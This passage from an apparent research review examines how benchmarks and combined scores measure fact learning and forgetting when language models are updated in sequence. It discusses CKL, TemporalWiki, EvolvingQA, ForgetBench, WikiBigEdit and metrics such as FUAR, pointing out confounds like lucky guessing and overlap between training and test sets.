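To measure this, Poerner and colleagues first removed questions whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as which company makes the Fiat Multipla. BERT-base's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3%. They then removed questions about people whose first name or surname BERT associated with the right answer, and the score fell to 20.2%. A version of BERT that received a learned vector for each subject instead of its name lost less than one point over both steps, so harder questions don't explain BERT-base's drop.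 CKL leaves out probes whose answer overlaps with the subject, but this filter doesn't remove clues like Marais's name.

*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists other studies from the same period that found models gave inconsistent answers to paraphrases and handled negation badly. Most of this work used BERT, which is far weaker than current models, so the size of the effects has probably changed. But guessing is still a problem for older benchmarks, because their probes allow it.

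### How a change in guessing can move both scores

The log-likelihood of an answer has two parts:

log p(answer | subject, template) = log p(answer | template) + log [p(answer | subject, template) / p(answer | template)]

The first part is how likely the answer is from the template alone. The second is what the subject adds, which includes real knowledge and clues from the name. An update can change the first part without teaching or erasing any particular fact. For example, training on clear biographical sentences could make the model more likely to put a city after "was born in". This would make the right city more likely for people in both the learning set and the retention set.

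Accuracy can move in the same way. Suppose a model knows 20% of the facts in a set and guesses 10% of the rest correctly, for a score of 28%. If an update makes 15% of its guesses correct, its score rises to 32%, even though it has learned nothing about the subjects. If it also forgets a tenth of the facts it knew, its score is still about 30%, so it appears to have improved even though it knows fewer facts. If the same thing happens in the learning set, both scores rise.

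TemporalWiki is vulnerable to this because it uses the same format for changed and unchanged facts and doesn't separate them by relation. CKL and LAMA-CKL put different relations in the two sets, so a change in guessing may have the opposite effect there. If the new text makes names in the news more likely, guesses will improve for questions about those names and get worse for others, which would look like a trade-off between learning and retention. Some of the borderline facts in LAMA-CKL's retention set may be lucky guesses.

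Researchers could adapt Cao and colleagues' test without the subject as a control. They would score each template with the real subject and with a neutral phrase such as "this person", both before and after the update. If the answer became more likely by the same amount in both cases, the gain came from the template. This control would not remove clues from names. Removing those would require a filter like the one Poerner and colleagues used.

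### Twenty facts, one after another

O'Neill and colleagues largely avoided lucky guesses by inventing their facts, most of which contradict what the model already knows. One is that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They wrote five types of question about each fact:

- Recall asks for the fact, such as how Zorvathine changes state.
- Paraphrase asks for it in other words, such as what happens to Zorvathine below −10 °C.
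- Application asks how to use it, such as how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid.
- Composition combines it with other knowledge, such as whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen and stay solid.
- Counterfactual questions set it against what one would normally expect, such as how Zorvathine, unlike an ordinary metal, responds to cooling.

One model graded the answers and another confirmed the grades. Strict grading required the exact conclusion the question asked for, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that stated the relevant fact without using it properly. For the container question, saying that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C would pass only under lenient grading. Under lenient grading, the original model got 4% right without being told the facts and 91% with the relevant fact in its prompt.

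In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on twenty facts in turn. Each fact had a new LoRA adapter, which was merged into the weights before training on the next fact. One version of the training used the bare statement of the fact in two fixed formats. The other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, practical consequences and contrasts with ordinary knowledge.

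After training on just one fact with repeated statements, the model's lenient score was already 26 to 28 points above its strict score, so it could often state a fact it couldn't use. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, as did the 4B model when all its weights were trained. Eight times as much repetition didn't consistently improve the model's use of a fact.

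The final scores on the first nineteen facts were 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples, using strict scoring and excluding counterfactual questions. On a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%. O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation, in which the model learns to match a copy of itself that has the fact in its prompt. Three versions retained between 13% and 31%, even though they used the varied prompts.

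They then tested whether the difference came from how the model was trained on the original fact or on the later facts. They taught the model one of 24 original facts and then the same ten later facts, choosing the type of training separately for each stage. The table gives strict accuracy on the original fact after both stages.

| Training for the original fact | Later facts repeated (%) | Later facts varied (%) |
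|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Varied examples for the later facts raised retention by 37.6 points on average (95% interval 28.9 to 46.3), but varying the examples for the original fact made no clear difference (−2.4 points, interval −9.2 to 4.1).

O'Neill and colleagues also tracked the log-probability of one standard statement of each fact. After the repeated-statement training, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases across three runs. In these cases, the median statement still kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned it. Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 (68.8%) included content from a fact taught later. After training on varied examples, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in only three cases.

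This result suggests that much of what the model learned survived, but it doesn't show that the model could still recover the answers. The measured statement includes an invented name such as Zorvathine, and training may have made the name itself more likely, not just its link to the melting point. The later lessons could also have made short statements of strange facts more likely in general. Measuring invented facts the model had never been taught would show the size of that second effect. O'Neill and colleagues say that their evidence for lost access is indirect and rests on a single statement per fact.

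They also caution that 24 training steps on one repeated sentence change the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, so the better retention with varied examples may come partly from smaller updates. They add that the training damaged the model's general abilities. After the model was taught twenty facts with varied examples, its score on a mixed test of mathematics, general knowledge and following formats fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

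General damage can't explain all the forgetting, though. With the taught facts put back into the prompt after the varied training, the model answered 77.4% of application and composition questions correctly. Without them, it correctly answered 45.6% of these questions about the first nineteen facts. So it could still use many facts that it couldn't recall on its own.

### Erased or merely out of reach

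Earlier work had suggested that models can lose access to abilities they still have. According to Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Kotha and colleagues (2024) proposed that fine-tuning makes a model favour its newly learned abilities without removing the old ones. Kotha and colleagues' evidence came from synthetic data and small models. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, likewise attribute many drops in performance to a model losing the ability to apply its knowledge to the task, while keeping the knowledge itself.

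Sun and colleagues looked for this "pseudo forgetting" in larger models, using tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They took questions that a model had answered correctly before learning new tasks but got wrong afterwards. For each question, they searched for a meaningless string of text that would restore the right answer when added to the instruction. They found one for more than 90% of the questions.

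This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the search was guided by the correct answer or by part of the reasoning that leads to it, and many of the tasks have only two or three possible answers. A high recovery rate would be convincing only if the same search mostly failed on a model that had never learned the task. The results also concern skills, which may not behave like single facts.

For facts, Palit and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Their correction to OLMo, which removes a single direction from each weight matrix's update, restores old answers without using the old facts. It also worked after they taught the model which companies make certain real products. The product often hints at the kind of company, as a car model suggests a carmaker. Recall of unrelated old facts fell and did not recover even after the model had learned all the new ones, but the correction brought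 most of the old facts back. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. So even forgetting that lasts throughout an experiment may be mostly a loss of access to the facts.

Their explanation also fits O'Neill and colleagues' finding that wrong answers often contained later facts. If training moves the model towards the new answers in general, it will give those answers to old questions too. However, O'Neill and colleagues did not test this mechanism, and Palit and colleagues also found a slower kind of damage that removing the shared direction didn't repair.

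Likelihood and free answers can therefore give different results for retention without either being wrong. If the model doesn't give a fact when asked, the fact is lost to the user, even if it is still in the weights. Whether it is still there matters more to someone choosing an update method, because a small correction may bring back a hidden fact, while an erased one has to be taught again.

Brief retraining is one way to tell whether a model has lost a fact or merely fails to produce it, but only if the retraining material doesn't contain the test answers. CKL's retraining of T5 on T-REx questions didn't settle the matter because its material did contain them. Retraining on one group of old facts and testing another would be more informative. If the second group also recovered, the model must have kept much of it.

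## Testing over a sequence of updates

A model in regular use needs many updates, and test results after the first do not always predict results after later ones. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Carpe Diem*, trained T5 on six successive months of changes to Wikipedia. After the first month, plain training had raised the exact-match score on new facts and lowered it on old ones, consistent with a trade-off. After every later month, the updated model scored below the frozen model on both.

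A model that is updated repeatedly can also forget what it learned from earlier updates, which a test with only one update can't show. In CKL, the second of two updates made T5 forget more of the news from the first than of the facts it had started with. Hou and colleagues say that each stage of fine-tuning after a model's original training can likewise weaken the results of earlier stages, so they want researchers to measure forgetting across the whole series.

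### A table of scores

Researchers usually record the results of such an experiment in a table, where R(i, j) is the model's score on the test for period j after update i, and row 0 is the frozen model. In this made-up example, each update trains the model on facts from one period, and the last column shows its scores on old facts that are not in any update.

| Model | Period 1 (%) | Period 2 (%) | Period 3 (%) | Old facts (%) |
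|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| After update 1 | 40 | 14 | 12 | 55 |
| After update 2 | 30 | 42 | 18 | 52 |
| After update 3 | 26 | 33 | 44 | 50 |

Backward transfer is the average change in the score on each earlier period, from just after the update on that period to the end of the sequence. A negative value means forgetting. For K updates, the formula is (1/(K − 1)) Σ [R(K, k) − R(k, k)], with k running from 1 to K − 1. In the example, that is ((26 − 40) + (33 − 42)) / 2, or −11.5 points.

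Forward transfer is the average gain on a period before the model has trained on it: (1/(K − 1)) Σ [R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k)], with k running from 2 to K. Here it is ((14 − 10) + (18 − 10)) / 2, or 6 points. It can serve as a rough control because update 1 didn't teach the facts of period 2, so the rise from 10% to 14% probably comes from practice with the format, better guessing or early hints in the text. Only the further rise to 42% came with the update that taught those facts.

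Papers define backward transfer and forward transfer differently. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Online Continual Knowledge Learning for Language Models*, compare only neighbouring updates. They define forward transfer as R(i, i) − R(i − 1, i), which this report calls learning. Their formulas give the example a backward transfer of −9.5 and a forward transfer of 27. Li and colleagues average the scores instead of the changes in scores. Without their adjustment for how hard each month is, their method would give 29.7 for backward transfer and 14.7 for forward transfer. Numbers from different papers are therefore not comparable unless the formulas match.

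None of these formulas includes the last column, where the model lost 10 points on facts it had known from the start. Backward transfer also depends on how much the model learned. A method that teaches the model nothing scores zero, which indicates no forgetting. If two methods each lose a quarter of their gains, the one that gained 40 points loses 10 and the one that gained 8 loses 2. This looks like a trade-off between learning and retention, although the facts were equally durable under both methods.

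### Old facts that no update teaches

EvolvingQA, the benchmark in *Carpe Diem*, has a separate retention set for the whole sequence. Kim and colleagues started from a T5 model trained on all of Wikipedia as of February 2023. They then trained it on six monthly updates, from March to August, each made up of the changed parts of articles that had changed by more than 500 characters. GPT-3.5 wrote the test questions. The retention set has 49,504 questions about articles that stayed the same for all six months, and each month has about 30,000 to 39,000 questions about new facts. Before testing, they tuned the models on 80,000 other questions about unchanged material to teach them the format.

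| Method | Old facts, March (%) | Old facts, August (%) | New facts, March (%) | New facts, August (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 5.17 | 5.17 | 4.82 | 4.03 |
| Plain training | 3.78 | 3.11 | 5.23 | 3.43 |
| K-Adapter | 4.64 | 4.45 | 5.52 | 4.25 |
| LoRA | 4.65 | 4.37 | 5.57 | 4.13 |

Each month has its own questions, so new-fact scores have to be compared with the frozen model's. August's questions were harder, and the frozen model's score fell by 0.8 points. LoRA's advantage over the frozen model on new facts shrank from 0.75 points in March to 0.10 in August, and K-Adapter's from 0.70 to 0.22. In all six months, both methods scored slightly higher than the frozen model on new facts and slightly lower on old ones, which is a weak form of the expected trade-off. With plain training, both scores ended up below the frozen model's. Kim and colleagues suspect that facts from different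 months blur together when every update changes the same weights.

The old facts are better separated from the training text than in TemporalWiki because the articles they come from never appear in that text, though other articles could still repeat them. Articles that go six months without an edit probably cover obscure subjects, which may be one reason T5 answered only 5% of the questions about old facts correctly. With a score that low, there was little room for a decline. Kim and colleagues tested each model only on the new facts from its own month, so the results don't show whether T5 still retained in August what it had learned in March.

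Unlike CKL, EvolvingQA tests whether the model stops giving an outdated answer. Each question about an edited fact has an old and a new answer. After August's update, a model updated by plain training gave the new answer 2.05% of the time and the old one 2.10% of the time. When it only had to choose between the two, it chose the new answer 47.6% of the time, compared with 46.5% for the frozen model. A system that looked up passages gave the new answer 21% of the time and the old one 4%, so the questions weren't the main obstacle. Kim and colleagues found that edited passages produced much smaller gradients than new ones. They suggest this is because most of an edited sentence matches the old version, which the model has already learned.

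TempWiki, from *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, uses a similar design with more recent facts. Its four copies of Wikipedia date from 20 November 2025 to 1 February 2026, after the training cutoff of the model it tests, Qwen3-8B. Each of the three intervals between copies has 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing. The benchmark uses the same 50 stable facts to measure retention throughout.

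In the original TemporalWiki, Jang and colleagues tested about 7,000 unchanged facts every month, specifically to measure stability. The paper mistakenly describes TemporalWiki as testing only changed facts, and presents the stable set as an improvement on it. The benchmarks actually differ in which stable facts they test: TempWiki keeps the same ones for the whole sequence, while TemporalWiki has a new set each month.

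Fifty facts are also too few to measure accuracy precisely. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 6 percentage points, and reducing it to one point would take 1,600 facts. At 30%, which is closer to the scores in the experiment, the standard error is 6.5 points. The researchers sampled eight answers to each question, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the uncertainty from having only 50 facts.

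The main results seem to show a trade-off for several methods. With SDFT, which trains the model on new facts while keeping it close to its own earlier predictions, the score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 after the first interval to 0.15 after the third. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, did best on changed facts, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The reinforcement-learning method GRPO was the only weight-training method whose scores on changed and stable facts didn't move in opposite directions. GRPO's largest gain on changed facts was 6.2 points, roughly one standard error, and GEPA's loss on stable facts was about the same size.

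The researchers then made a cleaner version, TempWiki-Easy, on which the trade-off largely disappeared. They kept only relations with a clear single answer, had a language model discard cosmetic edits, rewrote the questions and gave partial credit for partly right answers. SDFT no longer lowered scores on the stable facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones either. GRPO and another method, SDPO, scored about 0.22 on the last interval's changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the frozen model, with little or no loss on stable facts. The original trade-off therefore seems to have come largely from noisy facts and all-or-nothing scoring, but the researchers changed too many things at once to tell which mattered most.

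A simpler explanation for how little was learned may be that the training data didn't include the tested changes. The paper lists the 50 changed test facts separately from the 500 training facts. If the two sets don't overlap, methods that trained only on the 500 question-answer pairs had no way to learn the changes in the test. GEPA had an advantage because its optimiser received a reward for its score on the validation facts.

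Those pairs leave out the stable facts. Cartridges, a method that compresses articles into a small added memory, was trained on articles instead, and for the first interval the researchers deliberately gave it the articles about the stable facts' subjects. It may therefore have retained those facts well because it had just seen them again.

### Facts taught earlier in the sequence

Wu and colleagues measured retention only on facts from the training sequence itself. They turned Wikidata facts from 2019 to 2023 into short sentences and trained a T5 model with 222 million weights on them in date order, in a single pass. The frozen model answered less than 1% of the questions correctly, so it had almost no knowledge of these facts to forget. The table shows the average gain on each new period and the average loss on the one before it, for a stream in which each fact occurs only once. The last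 column is the loss divided by the gain.

| Method | Gain (points) | Loss (points) | Loss as a share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix-review | 9.28 | 4.49 | 48% |
| Plain training | 9.27 | 4.18 | 45% |
| RecAdam | 8.98 | 4.48 | 50% |
| LoRA | 8.46 | 4.34 | 51% |
| Modular | 7.97 | 3.96 | 50% |
| K-Adapter | 7.58 | 3.59 | 47% |
| Knowledge distillation | 4.96 | 2.82 | 57% |

Measured in points, the methods that learned more mostly forgot more. But all of them lost about half of what they had gained, and knowledge distillation, which trains the updated model to stay close to an earlier one, learned the least and lost the largest share. The share lost was also similar when Wu and colleagues varied the amount of training text. With a quarter of the stream, T5 gained 4.74 points and lost 1.94, or 41% of the gain, compared with 45% for the full stream. Most of the apparent trade-off therefore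 arises because models that learn less have less new knowledge to forget.

Some of the loss may come from correct updating rather than forgetting. Nearly all the facts in this stream (99.97%) are of a kind that changes over time. Unless a question specifies a date, a model that has correctly replaced last period's answer will be marked wrong.

Wu and colleagues also ran a stream with repeated facts, in which the score on the previous period rose slightly (by 0.59) after plain training. Rehearsal is the likely reason, although the two streams also differ in size and in their mix of facts. The researchers also tested GPT-2 Large, but it answered at most 0.25% of the questions correctly both before and after training, so its results can't be used to measure forgetting.

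*ForgetBench* (July 2026) tracks each taught fact for longer. It tests knowledge-editing methods, which change a model's weights to store individual facts, over a sequence of 500 edits. After every ten edits, the model answers questions about all the facts taught so far. A fact's age is the number of edits made since it was taught, so the tenth fact has an age of 90 after 100 edits. The average accuracy at each age forms a forgetting curve, and the half-life is the age at which accuracy falls to half its starting value.

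Half of the benchmark consists of the ages of invented people, such as Benjamin White, whose age changes from 50 to 37. The table shows results for AlphaEdit, by far the best of the four editing methods on these facts. The last column shows how much accuracy changes when the question is reworded.

| Model | Newest fact (%) | All earlier facts (%) | Half-life (edits) | Effect of rewording (points) |
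|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 56 | 27.5 | 39 | −5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 73.3 | 236 | −16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92 | 88.5 | 452 | −55.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 100 | 97.9 | over 500 | −93.0 |

Good learning and good retention went together here. The other three methods got at most 20% of the newest facts right and an even smaller share of the earlier ones. However, the researchers used each method at its default settings, so they didn't test whether stronger editing would cause more forgetting. The clearest conflict is between retaining facts and answering reworded questions about them. DeepSeek-R1 answered nearly every question in its original wording, such as "How old is Benjamin White?", but almost none when the wording changed.

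No later edit repeats an earlier fact in this half of the benchmark, so rehearsal can't explain the good retention. But ForgetBench doesn't test facts the models knew before the edits, so a method could damage those without lowering its score. AlphaEdit may have done such damage, since only 31% of the tokens in Llama 3 8B's answers were valid words or numbers after its edits.

The forgetting curves are also hard to interpret because only the earliest facts can reach a great age. With a test every ten edits, ages 0 to 9 have 500 observations in total, while ages 450 to 459 have 50, all from the first 50 edits. The model learned those facts before hundreds of other edits could damage it, so it may have recalled them better from the start, which could make a curve level off or even rise. In the other half of the benchmark, which has multiple-choice questions about a simulated social network,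 accuracy did rise with age for three combinations of model and method. Following the same group of facts through all 500 edits would show whether they became easier to recall.

### When the sequence gets long

TiC-LM has the longest sequence, with 114 monthly web crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. Li and colleagues used a quarter of the 440-billion-token budget for the first month and divided the rest equally among the other 113. They chose their training settings using only the first ten months, so later results couldn't influence the choice.

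They also varied the share of each update that came from the current month. One model trained only on the current month, another took half its text from earlier months, and a third gave every month so far an equal share, so the newest month eventually made up less than 1% of the text. Each cell in the table gives the score on the current month and then on earlier months, for models with 3 billion weights. The scores are log perplexities relative to a model trained from scratch on all the months, so lower is better.

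| Test | No replay | Half replay | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | −0.011 / 0.082 | 0.007 / 0.007 | 0.044 / 0.001 |
| Mathematics answers | 0.030 / 0.048 | −0.008 / 0.000 | −0.025 / −0.025 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 / 0.054 | 0.038 / 0.029 | 0.038 / 0.035 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.045 / 0.017 | 0.065 / 0.027 | 0.087 / 0.039 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 / −0.020 | 0.032 / 0.020 | 0.119 / 0.106 |

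General web pages show a clear trade-off. Replaying more old text improved the score on earlier months but worsened it on the current month, and so did lowering the learning rate. An even mix of old and new text was a good compromise. Part of the trade-off comes from the fixed training budget, because each token of old text replaces a token of new text.

On the other four tests, the two scores mostly moved together. Replay helped with both old and recent mathematics but lowered both scores on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions. Li and colleagues attribute this to which crawls contain the most useful text. The early crawls were the most valuable for mathematics, and NumPy, a programming library from 1995, is also most prominent in them. PyTorch came out in 2016, so replaying pages from 2013 uses up training on text that can't mention it. These scores therefore depend heavily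 on how much relevant text the model is trained on, which is separate from whether new learning erases old knowledge.

The facts on the held-out web pages may well occur elsewhere in the crawls, and none of these tests isolates single facts.

WikiBigEdit tests models over a sequence of updates, on a much larger scale than TempWiki. Thede, Roth and colleagues built it from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024 for *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (2025). It has 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight successive batches. They tested five models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Before training, the models couldn't answer about 82% of the questions on average. They were trained directly on the question-answer pairs, with ten passes over each batch.

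LoRA worked well for roughly the first 100,000 questions. After that, accuracy declined on both the taught facts and the retention questions, eventually to the level of the frozen model or below. Because both fell together, the likely cause is accumulated damage. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT broke down much sooner, within the first few hundred edits.

Thede and colleagues made LoRA far more stable simply by blending the adapter's new weights with its previous ones after each batch, which is called model merging. The merged model learned less at first but overtook ordinary LoRA after about 100,000 questions, so ordinary LoRA would have looked better in a test that stopped after two batches. The merged model also forgot very little, and later training sometimes improved its answers about earlier batches. Smaller changes to the weights thus reduced learning in the short run but improved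 both learning and retention in the long run.

The retention questions in WikiBigEdit are less independent of the updates than they should be. For each changed fact, Thede and colleagues looked for a similar fact with a different answer, to check whether the update had affected it. They describe drawing these similar facts from both unchanged and changed facts, so the training data may have included some of them.

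Another of their results points to overlap. They tried a retrieval system that stores the taught question-answer pairs and shows the model the two closest matches, without changing its weights. This considerably improved accuracy on the retention questions, which unrelated facts shouldn't do. Either the stored pairs contained some of the answers, or they showed the model what kind of answer to give. Showing the frozen model random pairs from the store would help to separate these explanations, because random pairs would still show what kind of answer to give but would rarely contain the answer.

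## Comparing methods without being misled by a single score

Researchers often rank update methods by combining learning and retention into a single number, but the ranking can depend on the formula. On LAMA-CKL, K-Adapter comes first when methods are ranked by facts lost divided by facts learned, while TAALM comes first when they are ranked by the sum of the two accuracies. The timing of the test and the strength of each method also matter. In Choi's study of 24 months of Wikidata changes, one method led by 4.9 points in month 23 and the other by 13.1 points in month 24. It is safer to compare how much each method retains at the same level of learning.

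### Dividing forgetting by learning

CKL's combined score is FUAR, short for "forgotten / (updated + acquired) ratio". For a single update, the formula is:

FUAR = points lost on unchanged facts / (points gained on updated facts + points gained on new facts)

FUAR divides the points lost on unchanged facts by the total points gained on updated and new facts, so lower is better. Plain training lowered T5's score on unchanged facts from 24.17% to 12.89%, a loss of 11.28 points. It gained 8.55 points on updated facts (from 1.62% to 10.17%) and 1.89 on new ones (from 1.88% to 3.77%). Its FUAR is therefore 11.28 / (8.55 + 1.89), or 1.08. Modular had the best FUAR, 0.28.

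FUAR only compares percentage points. Jang and colleagues explain a FUAR of 1 as one old fact forgotten, on average, for each fact learned, which would be right if the three sets were the same size. But the retention set has 17,474 probes, while the learning sets have 924 and 797. Plain training lost about 1,970 probes and gained about 94, or 21 lost for each one gained. That ratio isn't the rate at which T5 lost facts overall either, because the size of each set mostly reflects how hard it was to build.

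FUAR also depends on which learning sets go into it. For a smaller news collection, Jang and colleagues used only NewLAMA-Easy, and plain training had a FUAR of 1.53, apparently much worse than its 1.08 in the main experiment. Scoring the main experiment on NewLAMA-Easy alone gives 11.28 / 7.43, or 1.52, so nearly all of the difference comes from the choice of learning set.

FUAR can improve while retention gets worse. In the experiment with two successive updates, plain training's FUAR improved from 1.22 after the first update to 1.06 after the second. The second update slightly lowered T5's score on the original facts and lowered its score on the first period's news by six points. The formula can include facts taught by earlier updates, but this experiment left them out, so the six-point loss didn't count. The ratio improved because T5 learned the second period's news better than it had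 learned the first's.

An improvement on old facts counts as zero loss, so FUAR can't go below 0. Mix-review got a perfect 0 with GPT-2 although it gained only 1.2 points on new facts. K-Adapter with two layers gained 2.0 points and scored 0.13, because it lost a quarter of a point on old facts. If an update teaches nothing, Jang and colleagues write "no gain" instead of a score. Plain training and Mix-review both got that label when GPT-2 trained at too high a learning rate, though plain training kept 23.0% of the old facts and Mix-review kept 32.1%. Jang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that FUAR ignores gains on old facts and losses on new ones.

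A ratio doesn't show the size of an update either. On the smaller news collection, K-Adapter had a FUAR of 0.70 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 0.72 at 0.001. T5 lost 4.2 points and gained 6.0 at the lower rate, and lost 7.7 and gained 10.7 at the higher rate. These are quite different models, and which is better depends on what it is for. The nearly constant ratio is also consistent with a steady trade-off, in which each extra point of learning comes with about the same loss of retention.

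### Adding the two accuracies

Seo and colleagues add LAMA-CKL's learning and retention accuracies and call the sum Total Knowledge. The table gives this sum for Llama 2 7B, along with a FUAR-style ratio calculated from the same results. The learning and retention sets each have 500 facts, so the ratio here is the number of facts lost per fact learned.

| Method | Total Knowledge | Facts lost per fact learned |
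|---|---|---|
| No update | 1.000 | – |
| Mix-review | 0.879 | 2.5 |
| RecAdam | 0.893 | 2.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.932 | 1.6 |
| RHO-1 | 0.963 | 1.3 |
| K-Adapter | 1.124 | 0.02 |
| TAALM | 1.327 | 0.24 |

A model without updates keeps every fact in the retention set and learns nothing, so it scores 1. Four of the six methods score lower. Those updates may still be useful, because the sum gives new and old facts equal weight. The last column shows how much more a new fact would have to be worth than an old one to justify each update. Plain fine-tuning is justified if learning a fact is worth at least 1.6 times as much as keeping one, which may well be true for a model that mostly answers questions about current events.

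The best method differs between the two columns. K-Adapter learned about 63 facts and lost one, while TAALM learned about 215 and lost 51. TAALM is the better choice unless a new fact is worth less than a third of an old one. The choice between TAALM and its combination with K-Adapter is much closer. The combination's Total Knowledge is 1.307, and it is better than TAALM alone if a new fact is worth less than about 0.8 of an old one. With only 500 facts in each set, a difference of 0.02 between the totals could easily be due to chance.

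Both accuracies come from the epoch with the highest learning score, so Total Knowledge may have been higher at another epoch. If Seo and colleagues had picked the epoch with the highest sum of the two, and counted the frozen model as epoch 0, no method could have scored below 1.

### Averaging two perplexities

For TemporalWiki, Seo and colleagues report perplexity on Unchanged facts, perplexity on Changed facts and the plain average of the two. The average can improve while retention gets worse. In GPT-2's first month, for example, plain training improved the average from 376 to 347 because perplexity fell by 80 points on Changed facts and rose by only 23 on Unchanged facts.

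Perplexities also differ in scale, so the larger one can dominate an average. Suppose an update doubles the perplexity on old facts from 10 to 20 and lowers the perplexity on new facts from 400 to 380. The average improves from 205 to 200, even though the model gives each token of the old answers half the probability it did before, and each token of the new answers only about 5% more. Averaging the logarithms of the two perplexities would avoid this, because a doubling then counts the same whatever the starting value.

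In the TinyLlama results, the two scores are so close that averaging them hardly changes the ranking, but the average adds no information about a trade-off. The table also omits the model's scores before training, so it doesn't show whether any of the updates helped. It does list both scores, so readers can see that two of the averages for TAALM with K-Adapter are swapped. The scores for the first month tested, 1.980 and 2.194, average 2.087, but the table gives 1.9705, which is the correct average for the following month.

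### Checking the weights

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, also use a combined score, but test how much it depends on the weight given to forgetting. They fine-tuned three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on questions and answers from energy engineering and biomedicine. The biomedical material came from articles that appeared online between May and August 2026, after all three models had been released. Learning (A) is the rise in the percentage of 512 reworded questions that the model answered correctly, as judged by at least two of three grading models. Forgetting (F) is the average drop on five general tests, with any improvement counted as zero. The combined score is S = A − F, so a model without updates scores 0.

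In their own method, the original model first answers 9,600 general instructions. Fine-tuning then penalizes the model for changing its predictions on those answers. The table gives averages over the three models and two fields.

| Method | Learning (A) | Forgetting (F) | A − F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 15.2 | 28.1 | −12.8 |
| LoRA | 5.1 | 13.7 | −8.6 |
| RAFT | 16.2 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
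| InstructReplay | 15.5 | 2.4 | 13.1 |

RAFT, which trains on refined answers and also keeps the model close to its old predictions, learned slightly more than InstructReplay but forgot far more. Replacing S with A − βF, where β is the weight on forgetting, shows when RAFT would score higher. The two methods tie when β equals the difference in learning divided by the difference in forgetting, which for these averages is (16.15 − 15.49) / (13.96 − 2.44), or about 0.06. In the closest of the six settings, Shi and colleagues put the tie at 0.31. InstructReplay therefore ranks above all seven competing methods unless a point of forgetting matters less than a third as much as a point of learning. It also stays first if gains on some general tests can offset losses on others.

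They also give confidence intervals, corrected for the number of comparisons. InstructReplay's lead over the best competing method is clear in all three biomedical settings, but the intervals include zero in the three engineering ones. When they repeated training three times for the leading methods, InstructReplay won 35 of 36 comparisons.

The ranking also depends on the choice of tests, which these checks don't cover. Most of the forgetting occurred because plain fine-tuning made the models answer very briefly. On a test of following instructions, the median answer shrank from 190 words to 20. On MMLU, the only test that scored the likelihood of fixed options, plain fine-tuning lowered results by just 0.4 points on average, compared with 1.35 for InstructReplay. If the combined score subtracted only the average MMLU loss, plain fine-tuning would get 14.8 and InstructReplay 14.1, reversing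 their order. None of the five tests measures whether the model still knows particular facts, so the study is a good example of checking a combined score but provides little evidence about factual retention.

### Twenty-four months of changes

Choi's study tests particular facts, and it varies the time of testing and the strength of one method. Choi taught Llama-3.2-1B up to 200 changed facts a month from Wikidata, from January 2024 to December 2025, 4,739 in total. A second set contained well-known facts that had not changed and did not appear in the training data. The model passed a question if it gave the right answer a higher probability than wrong answers to the same kind of question, after an adjustment for length.

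The study compared two ways of training LoRA adapters. Cumulative replay trains an adapter every month on all the changes so far. The periodic scheme trains a large adapter this way every six months, and a small one on each month's changes in between. Both rehearse facts taught in earlier months, but neither rehearses the unchanged facts.

Choi kept the periodic scheme fixed and varied the rank (the inner dimension of LoRA's two matrices) of the replay adapter. A rank-72 adapter has nine times as many trainable weights as the usual rank-8 one. The first two columns give average accuracy over the 24 months in the training wording. The last two give the periodic scheme's lead over replay on the taught facts, in percentage points.

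| Method | Taught facts (%) | Unchanged facts (%) | Scheme's lead in month 24 | Scheme's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, rank 8 | 84.6 | 73.9 | +13.1 | +4.0 |
| Replay, rank 16 | 91.1 | 74.0 | +6.9 | −2.5 |
| Replay, rank 32 | 95.3 | 72.3 | +1.6 | −6.7 |
| Replay, rank 64 | 97.6 | 70.2 | −0.6 | −9.1 |
| Replay, rank 72 | 97.9 | 68.2 | −0.4 | −9.3 |
| Periodic scheme | 88.5 | 64.6 | – | – |

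The replay rows show a trade-off within one method. Between rank 8 and rank 72, accuracy rose by 13.3 points on taught facts and fell by 5.7 points on unchanged ones. But the first step, from rank 8 to rank 16, improved accuracy on taught facts by 6.5 points without lowering accuracy on unchanged ones. The pattern was similar with reworded questions, where accuracy on unchanged facts fell from 71.3% at rank 8 to 63.1% at rank 72.

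The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because ranks 16, 32 and 64 had only one run each, while the other rows are averages of three. The drop in retention also varies between models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, raising the rank from 8 to 72 increased the score on taught facts by 16.6 points and lowered the score on unchanged ones by only 1.2. Both models are small, and Choi didn't test rank 72 on the 3-billion-weight Llama.

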